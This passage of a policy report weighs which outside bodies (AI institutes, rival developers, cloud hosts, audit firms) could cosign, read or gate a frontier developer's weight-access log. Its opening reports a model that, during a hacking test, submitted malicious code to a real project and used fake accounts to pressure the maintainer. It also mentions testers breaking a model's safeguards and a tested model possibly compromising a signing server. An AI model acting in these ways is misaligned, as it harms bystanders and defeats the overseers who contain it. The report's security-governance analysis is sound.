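In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI published its own account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, from the same month, notes that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

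This counts against AISI as an operator of secure systems. AISI gave a model with strong hacking skills a route to the public internet and did not stop it from reaching a stranger's project. The lapse is weaker evidence against AISI as a cosigner, because cosigning is a far simpler task.

AISI responded better. Its researchers replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. They published this finding even though the episode reflected badly on their precautions. At a panel discussion on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient. A log reader that investigates its own mistakes and publishes the results would be a valuable addition to a panel of witnesses.

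The incident also points to a danger that most other witnesses don't face: a model under test might break into the machine that holds the institute's cosigning key. Institutes run some of the most capable hacking models, sometimes with the safeguards off. Such a model could then sign a false version of the log that protects its own weights. An institute's signing server should share no network, passwords or administrators with its test machines.

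AISI's work on Fable 5 raises a different concern, about discretion. Its testers wrote on X that they had broken the safeguards for simple questions within a few hours, and that after two more days their method sometimes worked for several steps of a hacking task. They posted this on launch day, so Anthropic must have given them the model in advance. Prompt publication is good practice for a tester, but a log reader who posted as quickly about a suspicious entry could warn the thief before anyone had disconnected the server. The agreement should therefore specify whom the reader must tell first and how long the reader must then wait before going public.

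### The EU AI Office as an enforcer

Unlike CAISSI and AISI, which have to request access, the AI Office can demand it. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act allow it to require information and documents and to evaluate general-purpose models, using independent experts if it chooses, according to RUSI. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month.

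The Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, so the AI Office has a legitimate interest in who can access the weights. But a witness only attests that nobody has changed the record, while an enforcer decides whether the developer broke the law. If one body did both, every entry it read could become evidence. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, so its lawyers would want each entry to contain as little as possible. An engineer who needed emergency access at night might hesitate to record the real reason. RUSI notes that developers are already reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

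The AI Office would be more useful as a relying party that asks for a cosigned checkpoint every day. It would normally see no log entries, but after a gap or an alarm it could use its legal powers to demand them, and the Act's confidentiality rules would cover whatever it received. The developer could not quietly drop this check the way it could drop one based only on a contract.

The European Commission's AI Office could also hold a cosigning key, since cosigning would not show it any log entries. No single national government directs the Commission, so the Office would be a witness that neither the US nor the UK government could give orders to.

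### A vendor's plan to give each institute a key

Hard Witness is a commercial design for auditing AI systems in use, and its web page invites institutes and regulators to run their own witnesses. The page lists no customers, and no institute is known to have adopted the design. A program on the AI system's server would record events as they happen, sign each one and chain it by hash to the one before. Witnesses in different jurisdictions would then sign the latest hash. To check the record, an evaluator would need only an offline laptop and two files, one with the evidence and one that identifies the witnesses.

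The vendor checked the protocol with automated provers and reports that they exposed two real bugs, which it fixed. It proposes a three-phase trial. The second phase would last four to six weeks and require signatures from three of five witnesses, with the institute holding at least one of the five keys. The vendor estimates that the institute's share of that phase would take about one engineer-week. Night cover aside, CAISSI could spare the staff even if the work took several times that long.

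The design records what an AI system does for its users, not who copies the weights, so a developer would have to adapt it for an access log. Some of the vendor's claims also go too far. The vendor promises that checking the record requires no trust in the company that runs the AI system, but the recording program sits on that company's server, and someone with full control of the server could keep an event from reaching the program. With the proposed quorum of three out of five, one dishonest witness would be enough to allow a split view.

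Giving each jurisdiction one key is still useful for an access log. It makes the common controllers easy to count, provided that each institute runs its own server and no two governments would act together.

### Choosing a job for each institute

All these institutes have the resources to cosign, and a developer can ask them to do so at little risk. In the seven-seat panel described earlier, CAISSI would take one of the two seats that the US government can safely direct. Reading the log is harder to assign because it depends on clearances and on what the developer's home state will permit.

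| Institute | Cosigning | Reading entries | Vote in the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Yes, within the limit on US seats | Only alongside a reader outside the US government | No |
| AISI (UK) | Yes, on a server isolated from model tests | As a second reader, if the home state agrees | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, though it is more useful as a relying party | Only after a gap or an alarm | No |
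| German and Japanese institutes | Yes | Not until they have a record of handling a developer's secrets | No |

Some entries may be secret. The Center for American Progress mentions that OpenAI has a contract to provide AI on classified systems of the US Defense Department. An entry that records the delivery of weights to such a system might be classified. A foreign reader could not see it, and many private US readers would lack the clearance, so a reader from the US government is the natural choice for these entries. The other readers could still use an entry's hash to verify that it is in the log.

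A US developer must also consider whether the US government would accept a foreign institute as a witness. The events of summer 2026 suggest that it would in normal times, but might withdraw its acceptance suddenly. AISI tested Fable 5 before its release and Mythos 5 in July, so the US government has tolerated a foreign institute using the models themselves, which is far more access than a cosigner needs. Between those tests, Lutnick's order applied to AISI's British testers as it did to other foreigners. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and the answer is not public.

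An order with the June wording would probably not affect a foreign cosigner, which has no access to any model. It is less clear whether it would affect a foreign trustee in the gate, whose share of the key helps unlock a model. A foreign reader falls between the two, because it never handles the weights but does learn where they are. Before appointing any foreign body, a developer should ask the Commerce Department for written confirmation that log checkpoints may be sent abroad, and ask separately about log entries.

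The confirmation would not bind a later secretary. If the government ordered a developer to drop five foreign witnesses from a panel of seven, the two US members could not form a quorum and the gate would stop. No choice of witnesses can prevent such an order, because it goes to the developer itself. The five would at least notice at once that checkpoints had stopped arriving, although the government might try to keep the reason secret. Preparing for such an order with a reserve policy that needs only US cosignatures would be a mistake, because an intruder could abuse it, as with any emergency override, and so could an official who wanted to change the record.

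A developer outside the United States may face the opposite problem if its home government objects to CAISSI. RUSI argues that the June order strengthened calls in allied countries for AI that Washington can't switch off. A European ministry might well refuse to let a US institute read a European developer's log. It would have less reason to object to CAISSI holding a cosigning key, as long as the panel could reach its quorum without CAISSI.

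## Rival developers and cloud hosts as witnesses

OpenAI and Anthropic could cosign each other's access logs. Both companies employ engineers who keep large services running at all hours and know how hackers try to steal model weights, so running a signing server would add little to their work. They also have reasons to care about each other's security, because if a foreign state stole one US developer's weights, the others would face a competitor that had paid nothing for training, and probably stricter regulation too.

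But a rival also wins customers when a developer gets bad publicity. If the rival's witness refused a checkpoint just before a launch, the rival might tell a journalist before anyone had checked whether the cause was only a lost reply. Or it might keep quiet about a real lapse and expect the developer to do the same for it.

Rivals also attract the same attackers. Security reviews reportedly rated Anthropic and OpenAI at about the same level, so a state that can break into one can probably break into the other. A cautious developer would therefore plan for all its rivals failing together and give them at most two seats in total on a seven-seat panel with a quorum of five.

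### Certificate issuers as log operators

For years, companies that issue website certificates have run logs that record their competitors' certificates. Google, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt all issue certificates and run logs, and Google also makes the Chrome browser. Cloudflare, Geomys and IPng run logs too. According to *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, by Let's Encrypt, Let's Encrypt logs every certificate it issues and lets all publicly trusted issuers use its logs. A log run by one issuer may therefore hold the evidence of another issuer's mistake.

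Most certificate issuers use only a few of the available logs. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a message to a mailing list on log policy, gave figures for spring 2026, when only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly. Other issuers relied mostly on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and Sectigo itself used one of Google's logs and one of its own. AI developers might likewise settle on two or three familiar witnesses, and an attacker would then know which companies to break into.

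It has also been hard to find enough log operators. Valsorda (2024), in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, estimated that the part of a log that accepts new certificates should cost less than $5,000 a year to run in the cloud. Even so, DeBlasio said that logging capacity had been a problem for several years because companies have few incentives to run a log. Because of this shortage, Google plans to have issuers run mirrors for one another, and Clements asks everyone who joins the test phase to contribute one. For the public launch in early 2027, Google (2026) plans to invite established log operators first, since they have shown that they can run such services reliably. If every AI developer that wants witnesses also ran one for the others, that would solve the supply problem in the same way.

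The log operators' record is good but far from perfect:

- A single flipped bit ruined DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log in 2021, and another ruined its Nessie 2024 log in 2023.
- Chrome retired DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log in July 2025 after what Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, called unrecoverable errors.
- IPng retired a log that September because a bug in Google's TesseraCT software had put incorrect data into the tree at two entries, as van Pelt (2025) recorded in *Retire halloumi2026h2*.
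- Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* gives that log an average uptime of 93% over 90 days, as measured by Cloudflare's own monitor.

An uptime of 93% would matter for a release gate. Suppose the gate needs cosignatures from four of five witnesses. If four witnesses were up 99% of the time and the fifth only 93%, the gate would lack enough cosignatures for about 29 hours a year, compared with under nine hours if all five were up 99% of the time.

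Outsiders, not competing issuers, found several faults. Andrew Ayer of the monitoring company SSLMate reported the flipped bit in Nessie 2024. He also found that at least 10 of the first 15 public logs running Valsorda's software had signed the wrong root hash for an empty tree. When an outsider pointed out missing data in a Cloudflare log, Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, replied that the company's monitor had detected the fault but not sent an alert. A rival that runs a witness may pay just as little attention to it, so failed checks should trigger an alarm automatically.

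*Follow up from weekly meet*, a message to the Sigsum mailing list, mentions worse incidents, including split views and a possible theft of a log's key. Websites usually survive the loss of one log because issuers can use others. An AI developer has only one access log, and a flipped bit in it could force the developer to start a new one.

A rival could also exploit such an accident in an access log by calling it evidence of tampering. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how the failure of Yeti 2022 worried commentators on Hacker News, Twitter and Reddit, although it had no effect on web users. The agreement should therefore give the reader a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, to examine the log before any witness speaks publicly.

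### Peer review in the nuclear industry

The US nuclear industry has a much more intrusive form of peer review. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they also fund. Its inspection teams include experienced plant operators. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, INPO's Jeff Place says the institute documents each significant gap and its causes, then works with the plant to close it. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites a nuclear consultant who says this oversight goes well beyond what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does.

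INPO keeps its reviews private, which makes it easier for a plant's staff to admit mistakes. But according to Claims Journal (2010), managers can't ignore the results, because chief executives must attend a meeting where they discuss the evaluations, and those whose plants did badly must answer for the results.

The plants also share the cost of a disaster, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, effectively makes them insure one another. Devanney, a commentator on the industry, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to want the other plants inspected properly. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise says that the industry supports INPO because it recognises that one utility's actions affect all the others.

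In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considers this self-regulation a surprising success. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC was overseeing the same plants. The two bodies still work closely together and jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international safety convention. GAO, the government's auditor, examined their relationship in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) after two members of Congress asked it to in 1990.

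AI developers lack two of the conditions that helped INPO. Most electric utilities had regional monopolies when they founded it, so a utility in trouble did not lose its customers to another. A developer that loses its weights may lose customers to the companies that cosign its log. AI developers also don't pay for each other's disasters, as INPO's members do. If they copied INPO's confidentiality without its shared liability, they would have a good reason to keep quiet and little reason to demand improvements.

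### How AI developers have checked one another

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems such as sabotage, flattery of users and willingness to help with misuse, and they published their results simultaneously in August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned, but that three of OpenAI's models were more willing than its o3 to cooperate with misuse, including requests for drug-making instructions. Anthropic wanted the exercise to help establish best practices for such tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

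This is modest evidence that rivals can publish unflattering findings about each other. But both companies had agreed to the exercise and published together, so neither had to decide alone whether to expose the other. The tests also covered publicly available models, not a secret security failure. Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over terms of use. A rival could stop serving as a witness just as abruptly, so the agreement should require several months' notice.

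The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, provides a more permanent channel. Its executive director told Congress that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and that members may share technical signs of an attack. A company that has just fought off an intruder could therefore send the intruder's network addresses to a competitor's log reader without seeing any of the log's entries.

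The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have used the agreement to exchange details of security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum also planned a trial with frontier developers outside the Forum. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

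The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) argues that information sharing and incident reporting serve different purposes and that confusing them leads to badly designed mechanisms. A witness's alarm about a rewritten log is an incident report, so it should go straight to the reader and whichever outside body the agreement names, rather than through a voluntary information-sharing channel between rivals.

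### Cloud companies as hosts, owners and competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to frontier developers, own shares in them and sell competing models. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the two companies' holdings from Anthropic's final prospectus. Microsoft (2026) reported a gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report on Amazon's stake in OpenAI, and Game Industry Library (2026) summarises a filing that gives Microsoft's stake. The Microsoft figure is a year old, and later investors have probably diluted the stake since. The hosting details come from Anthropic and from Lu (2026), a Chinese business report on OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue.

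| Cloud company | Share of Anthropic | Share of OpenAI | Hosting ties | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, without votes | About 5% | Anthropic's main cloud provider; partnership with OpenAI since February 2026 | Nova |
| Google | 13.4%, without votes | No known stake | Agreed with Anthropic and the chipmaker Broadcom on five gigawatts of computing capacity | Gemini |
| Microsoft | A stake of unstated size | About 27% in December 2025 | OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services; customers can also use Anthropic's models on its cloud | MAI |

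Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX, which has an AI division of its own.

Shareholders in a developer have a reason to keep a theft quiet. At the price Anthropic set for its stock market launch in November, Amazon's stake in the company was worth about $161 billion, so a 10% fall after an alarm would cost Amazon $16 billion on paper. Google would lose nearly as much, but it might gain some of Anthropic's customers for Gemini. Outsiders can't easily predict which interest would prevail. As Lichtenberg reports, Anthropic warned investors that its partners' overlapping roles create conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

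The shares give Amazon and Google little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this class of stock generally gains votes only when its holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's dependence on the two companies gives them more influence. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much computing it uses. Cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, also brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic might hesitate to dismiss a careless witness that supplied its computers and found many of its customers.

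A host is also a weak witness against attacks that come through the host itself. An intruder with full control of Amazon's cloud might be able to alter a log stored there, steal the key that signs it and use Amazon's cosigning key as well. Amazon's signature would then add no protection, though it would still help against an intruder who had broken into the developer's offices but had no control over Amazon.

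Cloud hosts, unlike other witnesses, can measure the traffic leaving their data centres, so they could notice two terabytes leaving a group of servers when the access log has no entry for a transfer. Cosigning can't show whether the log is complete, and this check could catch some missing entries, though a thief who copied the weights slowly could still hide the transfer in ordinary traffic. Reading the log would show the host how a competitor works, so the host should instead send its traffic records to the developer's log reader, who can compare them with the log.

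Cloud companies may also control other witnesses' servers. In the discussion of Valsorda's software, Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt noted that the logs of Let's Encrypt, DigiCert and TrustAsia all appeared to run on Amazon's cloud. A developer that appointed both Microsoft and OpenAI should count them as two witnesses controlled by one company, unless OpenAI kept its signing key on hardware that Microsoft couldn't open.

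Google also has influence through its software. According to its witness page, the team that runs its trial witnesses also develops Trillian, Tessera and TesseraCT, three programs for building and running logs. IPng, an independent operator, runs its witnesses on the same team's Omniwitness. In December 2025, in *Maintenance on IPng's Halloumi and Lipase logs*, van Pelt (2025) thanked Google's engineers for fixing a TesseraCT fault that affected every type of installation. But if several witnesses automatically installed Google's updates, Google could direct witnesses other than its own. For an access log covering Google's own models, a Google witness would not count as an outside body.

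### Competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. Competitors can break these laws by exchanging sensitive information, typically about costs, capacity, customers or plans for new products, even if they never agree on a price. An access log's growth gives some indication of the developer's computing capacity, the first entries for an unreleased model might reveal its launch date, and other entries might name the customers with private copies.

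The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat recent data about an individual company as riskier than old or combined data. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and distinguished technical details of attacks from prices and business plans. But in December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so companies have had to rely more on court decisions. Neither the EU guidelines nor the 2014 statement covers witnesses to an access log, and developers would need legal advice on the details.

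The Frontier Model Forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It has since said that its procedures ensure compliance with competition law, without describing them.

Cosigning a padded log gives a rival far less information than the Forum's members already exchange, and nothing about servers or launches. Engineers could still accidentally reveal something when they discuss an outage. The companies should limit those conversations to a named group of staff who have no role in pricing or product planning, and keep a written record of each one.

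A vote in the release gate raises a different problem, because it would let one company restrict another's output. If two or three rivals refused a request together, the developer could accuse them of a boycott even if each had a genuine security concern. The largest developers could also cause trouble by cosigning only for one another. If insurers began to require cosigned access logs, a smaller developer might then be unable to get insurance. The safest course is to cosign for any developer on the same published terms, much as Let's Encrypt accepts certificates from all publicly trusted issuers.

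### When rivals witness each other

If five developers each appoint the other four as witnesses, with a quorum of three, a developer could show two versions of its log only if two dishonest rivals signed both.

Staying silent about a rewritten log is easier than cosigning it and leaves less evidence. If an intruder rewrites one developer's log, the other four witnesses will refuse to cosign, and the gate will stop. This alerts the developer, but customers and regulators learn of the problem only if somebody tells them. Speaking out might, for example, win one of the four witnesses $50 million of new business. But if that witness sees a 40% chance of suffering a similar incident itself, and being exposed in retaliation would cost it $500 million, the expected cost of retaliation is $200 million. It therefore has a good reason to stay silent, as do the other three.

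The developers could avoid direct exchanges of favours by witnessing in a circle, so that A cosigns for B, B for C and C for A. This would help only a little, because there are so few frontier developers that their executives would still expect to need each other's goodwill. It would also give each log fewer witnesses.

Automatic reporting is better than letting rivals choose whether to report. Each witness's software could send every checkpoint it refuses to a body outside the industry at the moment of refusal. A company that wanted to keep a rewritten log secret would then have to disable its reporting in advance. The outside body could check for this by sending faulty checkpoints from a test log on unannounced dates and noting which witnesses failed to report them. Routine errors, such as a lost reply, would need to be filtered out so that the outside body did not start ignoring the reports.

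With such alarms, rivals would make useful cosigners alongside other kinds of witness, if they stayed within the limit of two seats in seven. They should not read the log or vote in the gate. The Frontier Model Forum could also run a single witness for the whole industry, much as INPO reviews plants for all its members. A developer should count that witness toward the two-seat limit on rivals. If the developer belongs to the Forum, it would help fund and oversee its own witness, so the panel should be able to reach a quorum without that witness.

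## Audit firms as witnesses

Audit firms don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than a rival to delay a developer's launch. They also already check other companies' records and sign the results for a living. But auditors usually come once a year, test a sample and report weeks later, whereas a witness must answer within seconds at any hour. Several of the biggest firms are also paid to help clients use the products of developers whose logs they might witness.

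### The firms and their work for AI developers

The largest accounting networks are Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG, and at least three of them have business ties with Anthropic. Anthropic's *KPMG integrates Claude across its core business and workforce* (2026) announced an alliance that will give more than 276,000 KPMG staff access to Claude. The two companies will also build products together for businesses owned by private-equity funds. PwC expanded its alliance with Anthropic in May and has launched a finance service built on Claude. Deloitte is a member of the Claude Partner Network, which Anthropic supports with money and staff.

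Specialist security assessors are smaller firms that test systems or certify that a company manages them properly. In January 2025, for example, Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mentions Irregular, which assesses how well models can hack. The paper reports little evidence that outside checks cover a developer's controls as a whole.

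Accenture, a consulting company that does not audit accounts, has the closest relationship with Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that evaluators led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside Anthropic, testing models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. No standards exist yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

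The newest bodies specialise in AI assurance. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, so a developer that appointed it would need to ask which companies they work for.

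AVERI's main product so far is a framework with four levels of assurance, set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The levels range from roughly the best of current practice to audits that could rule out significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two infeasible for now. In a conversation about the framework, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A witnessed access log would help a little with this, because a developer could not tidy up last month's entries just before the auditors arrived.

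No firm of these kinds is publicly known to cosign an AI developer's log. Accenture's evaluators will be present continuously, but their job is to examine models and decisions. The large networks run security centres that watch clients' systems day and night, so they have people who could keep a witness online. But those centres belong to their consulting businesses, and the audit side still signs its professional opinions periodically.

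### What an auditor adds

An auditor's training is useful when something goes wrong, though it adds little to cosigning. Auditors have to document what they examined and keep their working papers for years, so evidence of a rewritten log would probably survive until a court or regulator asked for it. They also carry professional insurance and can lose their licences if they disclose a client's secrets.

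An auditor's experience in judging controls matters most. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had written policies for handling security risks, but staff had not fixed a known flaw that the attackers used. An experienced auditor asks for evidence that people followed a policy. For an access log, that might mean choosing 25 copies of a model and asking the manager who approved each one for the reason. Ojewale and colleagues describe how such records are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Auditors have long practice in assembling them.

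Auditors also attend certain events in person. When a certificate issuer creates a new root key, browser makers expect an auditor to watch the process, live or on a recording, and report whether the staff followed the script. A developer could ask for the same when each witness creates its signing key.

Auditors owe their clients confidentiality, so an auditor who finds that a client has rewritten its log normally can't tell outsiders without the client's permission or a legal obligation. The developer should therefore consent in the original agreement to specific disclosures, such as sending two conflicting checkpoints to a regulator. If the auditor has to ask for permission after finding the conflict, the managers who rewrote the log may be the ones who decide.

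### A clean SOC 2 report compared with a cosignature

SOC 2 is the American accounting profession's standard for reporting on a service company's controls, such as limits on who can reach its servers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Cosignature |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the company's controls worked as described | Whether the log has only grown since the witness last signed |
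| Period | Usually three to twelve months | From the last checkpoint to the new one, perhaps a few minutes |
| Evidence | Interviews, documents and samples of records | A consistency proof that covers every earlier entry |
| Judgement | A qualified accountant's opinion | None |
| Checking by others | Customers can read the report but can't repeat the tests | Anyone with the checkpoint and the witness's public key can verify it |

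Sampling detects common failures much more reliably than rare ones. If managers skipped the approval for 5% of accesses, a random sample of 25 would include at least one such access 72% of the time. But a theft may leave only one entry. A log that grows by 300 entries an hour gains about 2.6 million a year, so a sample of 25 from a year's entries would have roughly a 1 in 105,000 chance of including it. Auditors improve these odds by looking first at unusual entries, but only if nobody has deleted them.

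Auditors may also detect tampering late. If an intruder rewrote the log in January, an auditor reporting on the calendar year might not discover it until the following winter, whereas a witness would refuse to sign the next checkpoint.

An auditor can examine things a witness never sees. She might find a nightly backup of the weights that bypasses the logging system, or an administrator who can switch logging off. Whether she looks there depends on the report's scope, which the company largely sets by describing the system it wants examined. A developer could have a clean SOC 2 report on the service its customers use while its unreleased models sit on a research cluster that no auditor has examined. Anyone relying on a report should check that the description includes every place that stores weights.

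Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A witnessed log could help enforce this. If the developer recorded each new storage site as an entry, the first entry for a site outside the audited system would show readers that the audit report was out of date.

### Designing, witnessing and auditing the same log

Suppose a developer hires one firm to design its access log, and the designers leave out backups because logging them would be expensive. A year later, the firm's auditors discover that an employee has copied a model from a backup. To report this properly, they must say that their colleagues' design was at fault, which could expose the firm to a claim for damages. Accountants call this a self-review threat. If the firm also runs a witness, its auditors would have to judge that witness's outages as well.

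Fees add to the problem. If the design work brings in $5 million and the cosigning $100,000, the partner responsible for the client has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel over one refused checkpoint. Using separate teams within the firm would help somewhat, but the same partners would still share the profits. A developer should use one firm to design the log, another to audit it, and neither as a witness. National member firms of one accounting network should count as a single firm.

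Accenture's position is harder to assess because money flows in both directions between it and Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, while Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion, at $200 million a year, the money would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, though it could be most of Faculty's business.

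Under the test of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting company whose programmers rely on Claude Code every day doesn't easily pass the operational part. Accenture could probably switch to another tool, but that would take time and money.

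Brundage and colleagues recommend stricter safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between audit firms and AI developers would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. All three safeguards would suit a witness agreement, and the disclosure should cover software alliances as well as fees.

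### What securities rules mean for Anthropic

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the firm that audits a listed company's accounts to be independent of that company. This requirement mattered to Anthropic even before it sold shares to the public, because the prospectus it filed in October 2026 had to include audited accounts. Rule 2-01 of the SEC's Regulation S-X bars the auditor from performing any "decision-making, supervisory, or ongoing monitoring function" for the client.

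A vote in the release gate is clearly a decision, and reading the log around the clock looks like ongoing monitoring. Cosigning might count too, although a firm could argue that it cosigns for outsiders' benefit and exercises no judgement. Anthropic could ask the SEC's staff for a view, but it would be simpler to choose another firm.

The rule also prohibits most direct business relationships between the auditor and the client, except for ordinary purchases. KPMG's Claude subscriptions might count as ordinary purchases, but building products with Anthropic almost certainly would not, so the rule would bar KPMG from auditing Anthropic's accounts while the alliance lasts.

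These restrictions may prevent the firm that audits Anthropic's accounts from serving as a witness, even though that firm must avoid close business ties with Anthropic. A firm with a large Claude alliance can't audit the accounts, but the SEC's rule doesn't prevent it from cosigning the access log. So the developer and its relying parties would have to write their own independence test into the agreement. They could borrow the SEC's ban on joint ventures, since a partner in a joint product loses money if customers hear about stolen weights.

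The audit committee of Anthropic's board could approve any other contracts the company has with the witnesses, so that a manager couldn't reward a cooperative witness with consulting work. The committee already has to approve in advance any other work that the financial auditor does for the company. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from some requirements for independent directors, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

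### Audits that missed serious failures

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, had passed audits by PwC before intruders broke into its systems in June 2011 and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. Somebody used one, for Google's websites, to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but did not warn the public. The certificate came to light in late August, after a user in Iran asked Google about a browser warning, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month.

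Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found outdated software on public web servers and a weak administrator password. A hands-on security test should catch such faults, but the audits had concentrated on whether DigiNotar had the right procedures. Fox-IT also found that DigiNotar kept its logs on the compromised servers, where someone had tampered with them. DigiNotar could therefore never be sure it had identified every fraudulent certificate.

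Frequent cosigning would have protected the entries that existed before the tampering, since the next consistency proof would have failed. It would also have made the break-in harder to keep quiet if the witnesses had a duty to report the failure. But intruders who controlled the servers could still have issued certificates without logging them. Preventing that required browsers to reject unlogged certificates, which they began doing only years later. Similarly, without a release gate, intruders who control the servers behind an access log could gain access without logging it.

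In 2016, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found that the Chinese certificate issuer WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. WoSign had also concealed its purchase of another issuer, StartCom. Its auditor, EY's Hong Kong office, had not exposed these problems, and Mozilla announced that it would stop accepting that office's audits. A cosigned log would not have revealed the purchase, but it would have made the backdating obvious if browsers had required every certificate to be in it. A certificate backdated to December 2015 would have been missing from that month's last checkpoint and present in one from January.

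Mozilla could penalise the auditor because browser makers decide whose audits they accept. AI auditing has no equivalent yet. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed US companies. Until such a body exists, a regulator or insurer that relies on the log would have to refuse a careless firm's cosignatures itself.

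In March 2026, TechCrunch reported that an anonymous writer, claiming to work for a former customer, had accused the startup Delve of fabricating evidence for compliance audits, including records of board meetings that never happened. The writer also alleged that the auditors did little real checking before approving the reports, which are of the kind that software companies show their customers. Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors issued the final reports.

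If the allegations are true, cosigning would have solved only part of the problem, because a witness would sign a log whether the board meeting in it was real or invented. But nobody could have produced a year of evidence in the week before an audit, because the entries for March would have to be in the tree that the witness signed in March. A forger would have had to invent each record on time, for months, without knowing what the auditor would ask about.

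### Which job suits an audit firm

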